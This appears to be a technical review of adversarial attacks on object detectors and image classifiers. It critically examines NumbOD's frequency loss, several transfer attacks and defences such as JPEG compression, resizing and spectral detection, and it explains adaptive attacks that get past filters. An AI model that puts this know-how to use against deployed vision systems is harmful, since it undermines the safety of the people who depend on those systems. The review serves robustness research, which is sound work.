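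| Change to the pixels, in grey levels (a, b, c, d) | J_lfc | J_hfc | J_lfc − J_hfc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: +8, +8, +8, +8 | 0.00049 | 0 | +0.00049 |
| Checkerboard: +8, −8, −8, +8 | 0 | 0.00049 | −0.00049 |
| Stripes: +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One pixel: +8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0 |

The stripes alternate at the highest possible frequency along the rows, but their energy is in a mixed subband, and NumbOD neither rewards nor penalizes changes in the mixed subbands, LH and HL. The 2022 attack uses different terminology, in which LH, HL and HH are all high-frequency components.

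For changes this small, SmoothL1(z) is z²/2, and the whole term reduces to a product:

J_lfc − J_hfc = (a + d)(b + c)/8, averaged over all blocks

The sums a + d and b + c are the total changes along the block's two diagonals. The term is positive when both diagonals change in the same direction and negative when they change in opposite directions, so minimizing it turns each block into a checkerboard. For example, if a, b, c and d are changes of 4, 2, 1 and 3 grey levels, the diagonal sums are 7 and 3. The gradient is proportional to 3 for a and d and to 7 for b and c, so all four values fall at first, but b and c fall faster. Once b + c is negative, a and d begin to rise, and the block moves towards +8, −8, −8, +8.

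The gradient of the frequency term is zero when δ is zero, so the term can only reshape a perturbation that the other losses or random initial noise have started.

### How strong the term is

The frequency term can affect the outcome only if it is large enough to compete with the other losses. With pixel values scaled to 0–1, it stays within ±(8/255)²/2, or about ±0.00049, for any orthogonal wavelet if SmoothL1 averages over the pixel values, as it does by default in common software. Going from a uniform perturbation to a checkerboard lowers the objective by 0.00098. Lowering the average of log c(true class) − log c by 0.00001 has about the same effect. By comparison, the dog box above accounted for a fall of 7.5.

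A loss term with a small value may still affect the perturbation, because the optimizer follows gradients. Zhou and colleagues used Adamax for 50 steps per image with a learning rate of 0.03. Adamax divides each pixel's gradient by the largest recent gradient at that pixel, so even a tiny term could determine how pixels change where the other losses have almost no gradient.

However, NumbOD also sets a weight decay of 0.02. Weight decay normally keeps a network's parameters small during training. If the attacker optimizes δ directly, weight decay usually adds 0.02·δ to the gradient, which pulls every pixel's change towards zero. The gradient of the frequency term at one pixel value is at most (8/255)/n, where n is the number of values in the image. A 640×480 colour image has 921,600 values, so at a pixel that uses the full budget, weight decay pulls at least 18,000 times as hard as the frequency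 term.

These estimates rest on two assumptions about the implementation, one of which is that pixel values run from 0 to 1. On a 0–255 scale, the term could reach 7.5 instead of 0.00049. The learning rate makes that scale unlikely, since an Adamax step moves a value by at most about 0.03, and 50 steps would cover only 1.5 of the 8 grey levels in the budget. On a 0–1 scale, 0.03 is 7.65 grey levels. The first step then uses nearly the whole budget, much like FGSM, and the remaining steps correct the perturbation.

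The other assumption, that the loss is an average, matters more. If the software summed SmoothL1 over all pixel values instead, the frequency term could reach 454 for the same 640×480 image, more than the 289 that the dog box contributes at the start. The frequency term would then be comparable in size to the spatial one.

The code would settle both points, but when an index of open-source software last recorded Zhou and colleagues' public NumbOD repository, it held only a licence and a README saying that the code would follow. DarkSAM's code has been available since 4 November 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DarkSAM* record, but it uses a different distance measure and different weights, so it can't confirm how NumbOD computes the term.

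### Results on nine detectors

Zhou and colleagues attacked 5,000 randomly selected images from each of MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 8/255. All nine detectors had a ResNet-50 backbone by default. Their mAP50 before and after the attack was:

| Detector | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50.98 → 0.38 | 74.45 → 0.54 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 51.28 → 0.27 | 75.09 → 0.22 |
| SABL Faster R-CNN | 50.70 → 0.47 | 73.83 → 0.71 |
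| Sparse R-CNN | 47.58 → 3.62 | 70.60 → 3.21 |
| RepPoints | 48.99 → 2.25 | 73.68 → 1.35 |
| VFNet | 51.31 → 5.49 | 73.95 → 1.96 |
| TOOD | 51.80 → 2.69 | 57.41 → 2.54 |
| Deformable DETR | 60.79 → 1.69 | 78.51 → 3.22 |
| YOLOv5 | 53.32 → 0.59 | 69.42 → 2.14 |

After the attack, no detector kept more than 11% of its score, and at the stricter threshold none scored above 2.03 on either dataset. The table covers two-stage detectors, one-stage detectors and a transformer, so it supports the claim that an attack on boxes and class scores alone works across detector designs.

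The three detectors that fell below 0.5 on MS-COCO are Faster R-CNN and two close relatives, which all use a softmax with a background class. The other six usually score each class separately, without a background class. J_cls was evidently designed for detectors with a background class, which may be why those three fell further. YOLOv5 fell almost as far without one, so the form of the loss can't be the whole explanation. The detectors also differ in how they generate and match candidates.

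On Faster R-CNN, NumbOD left a lower mAP50 than every rival attack that Zhou and colleagues ran:

| Attack | MS-COCO (clean 50.98) | PASCAL VOC (clean 74.45) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17.81 | 33.15 |
| R-AP | 11.30 | 47.46 |
| TOG | 8.90 | 5.25 |
| PGD | 3.96 | 7.46 |
| DAG | 3.36 | 5.44 |
| LGP | 1.49 | 3.41 |
| NumbOD | 0.38 | 0.54 |

On MS-COCO, NumbOD cut the detector's mAP50 from 51.0 to 0.4, while PGD cut it to 4.0. PGD left ten times as much mAP50, but both attacks make the detector useless to anyone who relies on it. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, NumbOD left an mAP of 0.06 and LGP left 0.12. The attacks differ more clearly on VFNet, where NumbOD left less than half as much mAP50 as TOG or LGP.

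The baseline attacks may not have been run at full strength. Zhou and colleagues gave NumbOD 50 steps but don't report how many PGD used. R-AP cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on VOC to 4.78 in the comparison by Chow and colleagues, but only to 47.46 in the NumbOD experiments. The two experiments used different versions of the detector, and R-AP's designers found it weaker on deeper backbones, but a tenfold gap suggests that the setup also mattered.

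On VOC, the comparison lists TOG and FGSM with the same budget of 8, but it reports a normalized mean squared error of 1.34 for TOG and 0.02 for FGSM. FGSM changes almost every value by the full budget, so no perturbation within that budget can have a squared error 67 times as large on the same images. Either TOG exceeded the budget in that experiment or its reported error is wrong.

The visibility measurements also provide weak evidence about the perturbation's frequency content. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and checkerboards raise it more than smooth changes of the same size do. If NumbOD had concentrated a full-budget perturbation in HH, its images should have had a high total variation. Instead they had the lowest of all the attacks on Faster R-CNN, at 96.14 on MS-COCO, compared with 97.24 for PGD and 96.28 for DAG. The perturbation may have been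 weaker overall, as its lower squared error than PGD's suggests, but in either case the figures show no sign of a strong checkerboard.

### Reading an ablation close to zero

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to find out what that part contributes. Zhou and colleagues did this on Faster R-CNN and MS-COCO, where the complete attack leaves 0.38:

| Version of NumbOD | mAP50 | mAP75 |
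|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Without J_loc (box positions) | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Without J_cls (labels) | 8.67 | 1.29 |
| Without J_lfc (penalty on LL change) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Without J_hfc (reward for HH change) | 0.39 | 0.07 |

The NumbOD paper concludes that no reduced version of the attack matches the complete one. The reported scores support this, but removing either half of the frequency term makes little difference. mAP50 rises by 0.01 of a point without the reward for HH change and by 0.03 without the penalty on LL change. For comparison, replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with ResNet-101 raised the score under attack from 0.38 to 0.60. The paper reports no repeated runs or error margins, so differences of 0.01 to 0.03 may be chance. It also doesn't test a version with both halves removed, so it doesn't directly measure what the whole term adds.

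The classification loss is the only part with a clear effect. Even without it, the remaining losses cut mAP50 from 50.98 to 8.67, presumably by shifting the boxes. But with the classification loss present, adding the location loss, J_loc, lowers mAP50 by only 0.03. This is partly because mAP combines box and label errors, so when the labels are already wrong, moving the boxes can't lower the score much further. Scoring localization separately might have shown a larger contribution from J_loc.

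In the ablation, the versions without J_loc, J_lfc or J_hfc all score 0.41 or less, well below LGP's 1.49 and DAG's 3.36, so none of these three parts is individually necessary for NumbOD's lead. The lead more likely comes from the classification loss with background as its target, the selection of boxes, and 50 steps with an adaptive optimizer. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the selection or the optimizer separately.

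The spatial term leaves mAP so close to zero that this experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from the frequency term, even if there is one. If the frequency term halved the remaining mAP, it would remove only 0.2 points where the spatial term leaves 0.4, but 10 points under a smaller budget where the spatial term leaves 20. The observed changes, from 0.41 or 0.39 to 0.38, are relative reductions of 7% and 3%. If they are real and the same percentages held at an mAP of 20, they would amount to 1.5 and 0.5 points.

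The tiny differences fit the estimate that the frequency term is too weak to matter. If the software summed the loss over all pixels, removing one half would leave the other acting strongly on every pixel. That might produce a more visible change, though the floor could hide it too. Repeating the ablation on VFNet, where the complete attack leaves 5.49, or at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 would make any effect easier to see.

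A more direct check is to compare the subbands of δ with and without the frequency term. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* makes a similar comparison for its classifier attack on CIFAR-10. Adding the penalty on low-frequency change reduced the average low-frequency distortion from 0.07 to 0.03 and left the success rate almost unchanged, at 99.94% compared with 99.96% without it. The penalty controlled the frequency content and made the perturbation harder to see, but it didn't make the attack more effective. Zhou and colleagues claim both benefits for NumbOD but don't report how much of δ ended up in LL or HH.

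## Other ways of joining the two domains, and transfer to unseen models

NumbOD adds a frequency loss to a spatial one and assumes that the attacker has the target detector's parameters. Other attacks combine the two domains in the limit on the perturbation, in the features inside the network, or in the images on which the attacker computes gradients. Most are designed to transfer to models the attacker can't inspect.

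More optimization steps can make a perturbation transfer less well. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) computed perturbations on one ImageNet classifier, the surrogate, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on other classifiers. Ten plain gradient steps fooled the other classifiers 36.1% of the time, and a single step fooled them more often. The extra steps apparently overfit the perturbation to the surrogate, which an attack designed for transfer has to prevent.

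### One representation for position and frequency

*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual limit on pixel changes with a limit on coefficients that describe position and frequency together. The paper tests the attack only on image classifiers.

An orthogonal transform such as the discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes a row of n pixels with n patterns. A frame uses more than n patterns, which overlap but still determine the row exactly. Kouni and colleagues use a Gabor frame, in which every pattern is a smooth bump g (the "window") multiplied by a wave:

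ψₖ,ₚ(j) = g(j − αk) · exp(2πiβpj/n)

Here j is the pixel position, k sets the bump's position and p selects the wave. The spacings α and β set the number of positions and frequencies in the frame, which has n²/(αβ) patterns in all. For an image, the transform runs along the rows and the columns.

Let Ψ be the matrix with these patterns as its rows, so that Ψδ lists the coefficients of the perturbation. The attacker then solves

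maximize L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where M = Ψ\*DΨ

Ψ\* is the conjugate transpose of Ψ, and the diagonal matrix D gives less weight to patterns that overlap heavily with the others. The permitted perturbations form an ellipsoid, whereas the L∞ bound permits a cube. Each of the 20 steps works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Multiply it by the inverse of M (strictly, of its real part), which lengthens the step in directions that the limit barely restricts.
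3. Rescale the result and add it to δ.
4. If δ has left the ellipsoid, replace it with the nearest point inside, (I + 2λM)⁻¹δ, after finding λ by bisection.

The attacker no longer has to balance two losses, a weak point of NumbOD. Kouni and colleagues compared this attack with AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel attacks for testing robustness, and with a version of PGD that masks Fourier coefficients before computing the gradient. The table gives the average percentage of perturbed images that fooled a classifier other than the one used to compute them. The defended classifiers come from RobustBench, a public robustness benchmark.

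| Classifiers | Baseline budget | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | Fourier PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 4/255 | 74.5 | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.4 | 44.0 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet, defended | 4/255 | 63.4 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| ImageNet, defended | 8/255 | 63.5 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 8/255 | 96.5 | 90.1 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 16/255 | 96.9 | 89.6 | 77.6 |
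| CIFAR-100, defended | 8/255 | 85.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 16/255 | 83.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 |

The margins are large, but neither baseline is a dedicated transfer attack, and the three attacks had different pixel limits. Kouni and colleagues gave the ellipsoid the same volume as the baselines' cube, but shapes of equal volume can extend different distances from their centres. For example, an 8 by 0.5 rectangle has the same area as a 2 by 2 square, but extends four times as far from its centre along its long side.

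The published settings suggest that the ellipsoid is very elongated. For ImageNet, n is 224, α is 1 and β is 112, which leaves only two waves, a constant and the fastest possible alternation (+1, −1, +1, −1). The window is as long as the whole row. A perturbation might repeat +8, +8, −8, −8 along the row, and its average over such a wide window is almost zero. Multiplying it by the alternating wave gives +8, −8, −8, +8, which also averages to almost zero. The perturbation's coefficients therefore stay close to zero even if it is much stronger than 8, so the limit hardly restricts it.

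If the code follows these settings, the attack can change middle frequencies far more than the baselines can, and step 2 pushes it towards those frequencies, which Tsuzuku and Sato found the most harmful on ImageNet. This would fit the table, where doubling the budget raised both baselines by about 8 to 11 points on ImageNet but the Gabor attack by less than one, as expected if the budget wasn't limiting the Gabor attack.

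In their example images, Kouni and colleagues measured slightly higher structural similarity to the originals for their attack than for the baselines, which is some evidence against very large changes in those images. Still, the comparison can't show that localizing a perturbation in both domains helps until someone repeats it with the same pixel limit for all three attacks.

### Disturbing internal features

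Classifiers with different final layers may still compute similar intermediate features, so an attacker can target those features instead of the surrogate's final output. *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this with information from both domains. The detectors it attacks classify whole images as real or AI-generated and do not locate objects.

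The attack, DuFIA, first estimates how much each intermediate feature matters. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, λ = ∂J/∂h, on altered copies of the original image. For the spatial estimate, the copies are darker versions of the image, and the attack averages their gradients. For the frequency estimate, the attack adds noise, multiplies the DCT coefficients by random factors and transforms back. It averages the two estimates and then searches for a perturbation that maximizes

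L = Σ λ ⊙ h(x + δ)

so that features which raise the loss grow and features which lower it shrink. The weights λ stay fixed during the search, because weights recomputed at every step would drift towards the surrogate's peculiarities.

Zhu and colleagues computed perturbations on the classifier UnivFD, with a budget of 8/255, and transferred them to five other classifiers. Averaged over all image sources, DuFIA lowered accuracy the most on all five, but its margin over the next-best attack was only 0.1 to 2.8 points.

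Their ablation compares the domains directly, on images from one source, CycleGAN. Zhu and colleagues average over all six classifiers, including UnivFD itself. Separating UnivFD from the rest changes the picture. Two of the other five were also at chance level on these images before any attack, so the last column leaves them out:

| Source of the importance estimate | UnivFD (white-box) | Mean of the other five | Mean of the three above chance |
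|---|---|---|---|
| Original image only | 15.4% | 43.5% | 39.6% |
| Spatial copies | 15.0% | 40.3% | 35.1% |
| Frequency copy | 8.5% | 40.1% | 34.0% |
| Both | 9.9% | 39.3% | 33.7% |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Altering the image in either domain improved transfer by 3 to 6 points. Frequency-domain changes worked clearly better than spatial ones only on UnivFD, where the attack doesn't need to transfer. Using both domains instead of frequency alone gained 0.8 points across the five classifiers, and 0.3 across the three that could tell real from generated images before the attack. The table has no repeated runs, so differences this small may be noise.

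### Varying the spectrum during optimization

DuFIA took its frequency alteration from the spectrum simulation attack, which Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*. Their targets were ImageNet classifiers. They reasoned that attacking many different models at once improves transfer, but that good surrogates are hard to collect, so an attacker should imitate new models by altering the input.

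To choose the alteration, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each DCT coefficient of the image. These "spectrum saliency maps" differed markedly between classifiers. Objects sit in the same place whichever model looks at them, Long and colleagues argued, so models tend to attend to similar regions while relying on different frequencies. At every step, their attack makes N random versions of the current image,

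T(x) = IDCT( DCT(x + ξ) ⊙ M )

where IDCT is the inverse transform, ξ is Gaussian noise and every entry of M is a random number between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. With ρ = 0.5, for example, a coefficient of 40 can end up anywhere from 20 to 60, before counting the noise. The attacker computes one gradient per version, averages them and takes an ordinary sign step. The finished perturbation may contain any frequency, since only the images used for the gradients have altered spectra.

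Long and colleagues report success rates 6.3% to 12.2% higher than those of earlier transfer attacks on ordinary classifiers, and 5.6% to 23.1% higher on defended ones.

It is less clear that the attack works by imitating models with other frequency preferences. If the loss were linear around the image, the gradient for one random version would be the original gradient with each frequency multiplied by its entry in M. Those entries average 1, so averaging over many versions would recover the original gradient and the attacker would gain nothing. Apart from chance variation when N is small, any benefit must come from the network responding differently at the altered images. Other alterations, including plain pixel noise, also produce gradients at altered images.

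### Transfer between object detectors

In *AugTrans*, Pandey, Mi and colleagues (2026) attacked black-box object detectors using only spatial alterations, with no frequency transform or frequency loss. They had full access to one Faster R-CNN and used a budget of 5/255. At every step, they averaged gradients over copies of the image that they had rotated, resized, cropped or padded, and added noise to.

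The resizing depends on the objects. The attack takes the three largest, computes their average height and width relative to the image, and stretches each dimension by a factor of

s = 1 + r · ρ, with ρ drawn at random between 0.2 and 0.5

where r is that relative size. If the objects fill half the image's height, the image becomes 10% to 25% taller, before a further random change of up to 10%. Some of the rotations also turn the image around an object's centre instead of its own.

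On MS-COCO, AugTrans cut the mAP of YOLOv5s (here the mean over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) from 32.6 to 2.06, while T-SEA, an earlier transfer attack, cut it to 8.6. AugTrans also reduced mAP to 2.8 on DETR and to 5.4 on DINO, a later transformer detector. The attacker doesn't need hand-drawn boxes, since using boxes predicted by the surrogate reduced the mAP of YOLOv5s to 1.93.

These scores are remarkably low for a black-box attack. AFOG had full access to a DETR with the same backbone and used a larger perturbation budget of 8/255, but still left the detector with an mAP of 4.1. The test images and implementations may differ, but the finding that a transferred perturbation outperformed a white-box one needs independent replication.

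Pandey and colleagues attribute their method's lead over T-SEA to its use of object sizes and positions. But they also raised the classification and objectness parts of the loss to the power 0.8 so that easily fooled objects don't dominate the gradient. In their tests, this change alone improved transfer by 37%, so the comparison with T-SEA doesn't isolate the effect of object-aware resizing.

AugTrans shows that an attacker can try to make an attack transfer between detectors without working in the frequency domain. Frequency may still matter, because spatial alterations also change the spectrum. Stretching an image by 25% turns a wave that repeats every 4 pixels into one that repeats every 5, and random pixel noise adds energy at all frequencies.

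### Two domains, or simply more variety?

The saliency maps motivate spreading a perturbation over both domains. If models locate an object in the same place but identify it from different frequencies, a perturbation that relies on the frequencies most important to the surrogate will fail on other models. Varying the spectrum discourages that reliance, and spatial alterations discourage reliance on exact pixel positions, so the two should complement each other.

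A simpler explanation is that any variety in the gradients stops the perturbation from fitting one model too closely. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) describes a family of attacks that blend images or shuffle and rotate image blocks, and attributes their success to averaging gradients over transformed inputs. The spectrum simulation attack averages gradients in the same way.

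Zhang and colleagues provide good evidence that variety helps without any frequency transform. They started the running average in a momentum attack with five extra gradients. Transfer rose from 55.6% to 60.7% when those gradients came from five ordinary attack steps, and to 64.4% when they came from five random points near the image. Both versions used the same number of extra gradients, so the difference came from where the attacker computed them.

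Variety can't be the whole explanation, though, because some kinds of alteration work better than others. Long and colleagues found that randomizing the DCT of small blocks, as in JPEG, did little for transfer compared with randomizing the DCT of the whole image. Both methods randomize frequencies, so the experiment shows that the form of the alteration matters, but it doesn't show that frequency alterations work better than spatial ones.

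Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *FACL-Attack*, tested whether the choice of frequency band matters. They trained a network to generate perturbations against an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale. One component randomizes the low and high frequencies of the training images and is meant to preserve the middle band, which they consider more alike across datasets. Another is a loss that pushes the middle-band features of the clean and perturbed images apart and pulls their low- and high-band features together. The average accuracy left on seven ImageNet classifiers, one of them the surrogate, and on classifiers for photographs of birds, cars and aircraft was:

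| Version | ImageNet classifiers | Birds, cars, aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 24.86% | 51.07% |
| Randomize all frequencies | 21.68% | 47.24% |
| Randomize low and high frequencies | 20.28% | 46.24% |
| Band-specific feature loss only | 20.70% | 45.36% |
| Low/high randomization and feature loss | 19.66% | 44.05% |

Randomizing all frequencies brought at least two-thirds of the improvement that came from randomizing selected bands. Yang and colleagues report that their approach beats full-spectrum randomization by 2.02 and 3.19 points, but those figures are for their complete attack. It is unclear from the paper whether the full-spectrum version included the feature loss. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with the third row, and the advantage shrinks to 1.4 and 1.0 points.

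Even that may have little to do with bands. In their formula, the Gaussian noise covers the whole spectrum, including the middle band, and the random factors lie between 0.99 and 1.01. Such a factor changes a middle-band coefficient of 100 by at most 1, while noise with their standard deviation of 8 typically changes it by about 8. As printed, the two randomizations are therefore almost the same. The feature loss is better evidence that bands matter, since it improved transfer without any randomization, but Yang and colleagues didn't compare it with an equally elaborate loss that ignores frequency.

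Another way to separate the explanations is to control frequency without adding randomness. Sharma and colleagues did this with fixed low-frequency masks, which improved attacks on defended classifiers but not transfer between ordinary ones. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fixed filter, to weaken the gradient's high frequencies when attacking multimodal language models. The attack also includes a loss on high-frequency features, so its overall gains don't isolate the filter's effect.

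For classifiers, the evidence suggests that variety is the main cause of transfer. The choice of frequencies seems to contribute less, and the evidence for it is weaker. In DuFIA's ablation, the closest to a side-by-side test of the two domains, spatial and frequency alterations transferred about equally well.

None of these papers ran such a comparison on object detectors. It would need three runs with the same surrogate, loss, number of gradients per step and average size of alteration. The attacker would alter the copies spatially in one run, spectrally in another, and in the third alter half of them spatially and half spectrally. If the mixed attack transferred better than both of the others, the two domains would be contributing something different. If all three transferred equally well, variety would be enough to explain the gain.

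## Which defences a combined perturbation survives

Websites compress images and software resizes them, which can weaken a perturbation before it reaches the detector. An operator who expects an attack can also filter the images, reject those with an unusual spectrum, or train the detector on perturbed images. Zhou and colleagues tested NumbOD against several defences and report that it survives them. Whether it survives because it combines the pixel and frequency domains depends on what each defence removes.

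### What a filter leaves of a perturbation

A linear filter F turns a perturbed image x + δ into F(x) + F(δ), the filtered image plus whatever remains of the perturbation. The defence works only if the detector can still find the objects in F(x) and is not misled by F(δ).

How much remains depends on how the attacker divides the budget between frequency bands. Take a block of 2×2 pixels, the Haar wavelet and a budget of 8. A perturbation in a single subband can have a coefficient of 16 there. One that uses all four subbands equally, such as +8, +8, +8, −8, has coefficients of only 8. The squared changes add up to 256 in every case, and the table shows how much of that total two simple filters leave:

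| Perturbation | Size of LL, LH, HL, HH | Left if the filter removes HH | Left if it averages each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in HH | 0, 0, 0, 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Spread evenly | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 75% | 25% |
| All in LL | 16, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 100% |

If the perturbation is spread out, part of it always survives filtering, but its largest coefficient is halved. If a detector failed only when some coefficient exceeded 10, the spread perturbation wouldn't fool it even without a filter.

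An attacker who knows the filter has little reason to spread the perturbation across frequency bands. Neither filter alters LL, and a defender can hardly remove that band, since RetinaNet kept only 30% of its score without low frequencies. Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency attacks got past defended classifiers in this way. Spreading is mainly useful to an attacker who knows neither the filter nor the bands to which the detector is sensitive.

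A white-box attacker doesn't need a frequency term to target the bands that pass a filter. If F is the matrix of a linear filter and g is the gradient of the loss at its output, the gradient at the original pixels is Fᵀg. When the filter removes HH, this gradient has no HH component, so PGD run through the filter automatically works on the surviving bands. Taking the sign of the gradient puts some change back into HH, which uses part of the budget but has no other effect because the filter removes it.

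This is a simple adaptive attack, computed with full knowledge of the defence. A filter that stops perturbations computed without taking the filter into account may still fail when the attacker includes it in the computation.

### Compression and blurring

JPEG compression divides each cosine coefficient of an 8×8 block by a step size, rounds the result and multiplies it by the step size again. This works as a defence when the perturbation is too small to change the rounded values. Suppose the step size is 20. If an attack raises a coefficient from 3 to 8, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. But if an attack lowers a coefficient from 33 to 25, the value after compression falls from 40 to 20, so compression turns a change of 8 into a change of 20.

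The rounding in image compression also stops ordinary gradient attacks, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Attackers get around this with a straight-through estimator, which compresses the image in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged.

In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used this estimator against FD-JPEG, a version of JPEG designed as a defence. They placed FD-JPEG in front of an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and tested it on the Inria Person dataset, scoring only detections of people. Compression lowered AP50 from 95.96 to 89.92 on unperturbed images and from 93.31 to 84.44 under NumbOD. It therefore did more harm than the attack, which on its own lowered AP50 by less than 3 points.

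That detector already resisted NumbOD, so compression had little damage to repair. The experiment doesn't show whether JPEG would protect an ordinary detector, on which NumbOD is far more effective.

The evidence that compression fails against a determined attacker is stronger for classifiers. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) reports results for FACE, an older defence that compresses an image's wavelet bands separately. A ResNet-34 classifier with FACE reached 93.4% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, but 0.0% under 100 steps of a self-adjusting version of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

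Blurring works as a defence only if the harmful part of δ is finer than the detail the detector needs. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel leaves less than 2% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every 2 pixels, 29% for one that repeats every 4, 73% for every 8 and 98% for every 32.

A wider blur would weaken the longer waves too, but at a cost to the detector's accuracy, especially on small objects.

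### Resizing

Resizing is meant to defend against attacks that depend on fine detail or on how the perturbation lines up with the detector's feature grid.

Pixel attacks vary widely in how well they survive defences, even when they don't control frequency. In Chow and colleagues' comparison, modestly reducing the image size undid most of the damage from DAG but much less of the damage from TOG.

Detectors commonly scale their inputs to a standard size, so resizing can happen even when no one intends it as a defence. If an attacker computes δ at that size and then saves the picture at its original dimensions, the perturbation is resized twice, once when the attacker saves the picture and again when the detector loads it.

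AFOG, the pixel attack on transformer detectors, may be an example. DETR's reported mAP under AFOG is 13.23% at the size used for the attack and 66.56% after resizing to the original dimensions. If these figures are right, resizing undid most of the attack, but they need checking. In Yahn and colleagues' main experiments, the same type of detector scored 42.1 on unperturbed COCO images and 4.1 under AFOG. Resized, perturbed images shouldn't score far above clean ones, so the two percentages, if correct, must come from a different measure or test.

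An adaptive attacker can account for resizing to a fixed size by differentiating through the scaling step. If the defender picks the size at random, the attacker can average gradients over several sizes, much as AugTrans does to improve transfer. The perturbation then has to work at all of those sizes, which leaves less of the budget for details that help at only one.

### Looking for the perturbation in the spectrum

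A defender can also try to detect perturbations without altering the image. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, computed the Fourier transform of each colour channel, kept the magnitudes, and trained a simple classifier on them to separate clean images from perturbed ones. The method needs no access to the model under attack. It assumes that perturbations leave traces in the spectrum that are rare in natural images, and that future attacks will leave the same traces as the training attacks.

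The paper's abstract gives a detection accuracy of 99.3% on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255. That figure is the share of perturbed images that the method caught and doesn't count false alarms. Lorenz and colleagues also report the F1 score, which does. If their test set contained equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, one can work out the false alarms from it:

| Budget | Attack success without the defence | Perturbed images flagged | Clean images flagged (calculated) |
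|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 99.3% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 91.3% | 45% |
| 2/255 | 100% | 72.0% | 67% |
| 1/255 | 99.9% | 56.3% | 55% |

On ImageNet, at a budget of 1/255, the method flagged clean and perturbed images about equally often, which is roughly chance level. The attack still succeeded on nearly every image, so an attacker could defeat this defence by using a smaller budget, without knowing how it works. The method was more reliable on CIFAR-10, with about 4% false alarms at 8/255.

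The F1 score also depended on the type of attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 94 out of 100 against a version of PGD but only 60 against FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Lorenz and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack, which could be as simple as adding a penalty to the loss for spectral changes that the classifier recognizes.

If NumbOD's frequency term worked as intended, it would make a perturbation easier to detect with a spectral test, because it would concentrate the change at high frequencies, where natural images have little energy. An attacker could better evade the test by giving the perturbation a spectrum similar to the photograph's, with most of the change at low frequencies.

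*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a newer method, describes each image with 51 numbers, including 9 from the Fourier spectrum and 39 from brightness gradients. Small classifiers trained on these numbers were 97.8% to 99.75% accurate on attacks seen in training and 86.17% to 99.6% accurate on others. Because the classifiers use all these features together, it is hard to attribute their accuracy to the spectrum.

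Yang and colleagues also point to earlier work by Carlini and Wagner, who got past multiple attack-detection methods by designing a loss for each one. A defence's high accuracy on attacks that ignore it is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows about it. Lorenz and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both worked with image classifiers. The same spectral tests examine only the image, so they could run in front of an object detector, but their accuracy may differ on large street scenes.

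### NumbOD's own tests

Zhou and colleagues first degraded the perturbed images with brightness and spatter corruptions. They report that the average mAP50 stayed below 25% even at the highest severity.

Brightening and spatter are not well suited to removing a perturbation. Brightening adds similar amounts to neighbouring pixels, so it leaves the perturbation δ nearly unchanged except where pixels reach the maximum of 255. Spatter imitates drops on a lens and covers only parts of δ. Neither corruption removes a particular frequency band, so if NumbOD survives them, we learn little about its frequency content.

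The 25% limit is also loose. Without corruption, NumbOD reduced every detector's mAP50 to 5.49 or less. A score near 25 would mean that corruption had undone a substantial part of the attack, especially since severe corruption makes objects harder to find in clean images too. The proper comparison is with clean images that have the same corruption.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the detector instead of the image. Pruning sets some of the network's weights to zero, and fine-tuning trains the network further. They report that pruning, fine-tuning and adversarial training changed the outcome by less than 2.5 points.

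It isn't surprising that a combined perturbation survives pruning and fine-tuning, since neither procedure optimises the detector to resist perturbations. If the attacker computes δ afresh on the modified detector, this is an ordinary white-box attack. If the attacker reuses an old δ, the experiment tests transfer between two nearly identical models, which is much easier than between different designs.

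NumbOD's published tests don't include JPEG compression, blurring or resizing, all of which tend to weaken the high frequencies that NumbOD's frequency term favours. If the term works as Zhou and colleagues intended, the attack should be unusually vulnerable to these defences. If the term is instead as weak as its size suggests, NumbOD should withstand them about as well as a pixel attack of similar strength.

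### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, or training on perturbed images, is the only defence in NumbOD's tests that directly targets small perturbations. The resulting robustness depends on the perturbations used in training, so a model trained only on weak perturbations, or only on those within a smaller budget, may fail against a stronger attack.

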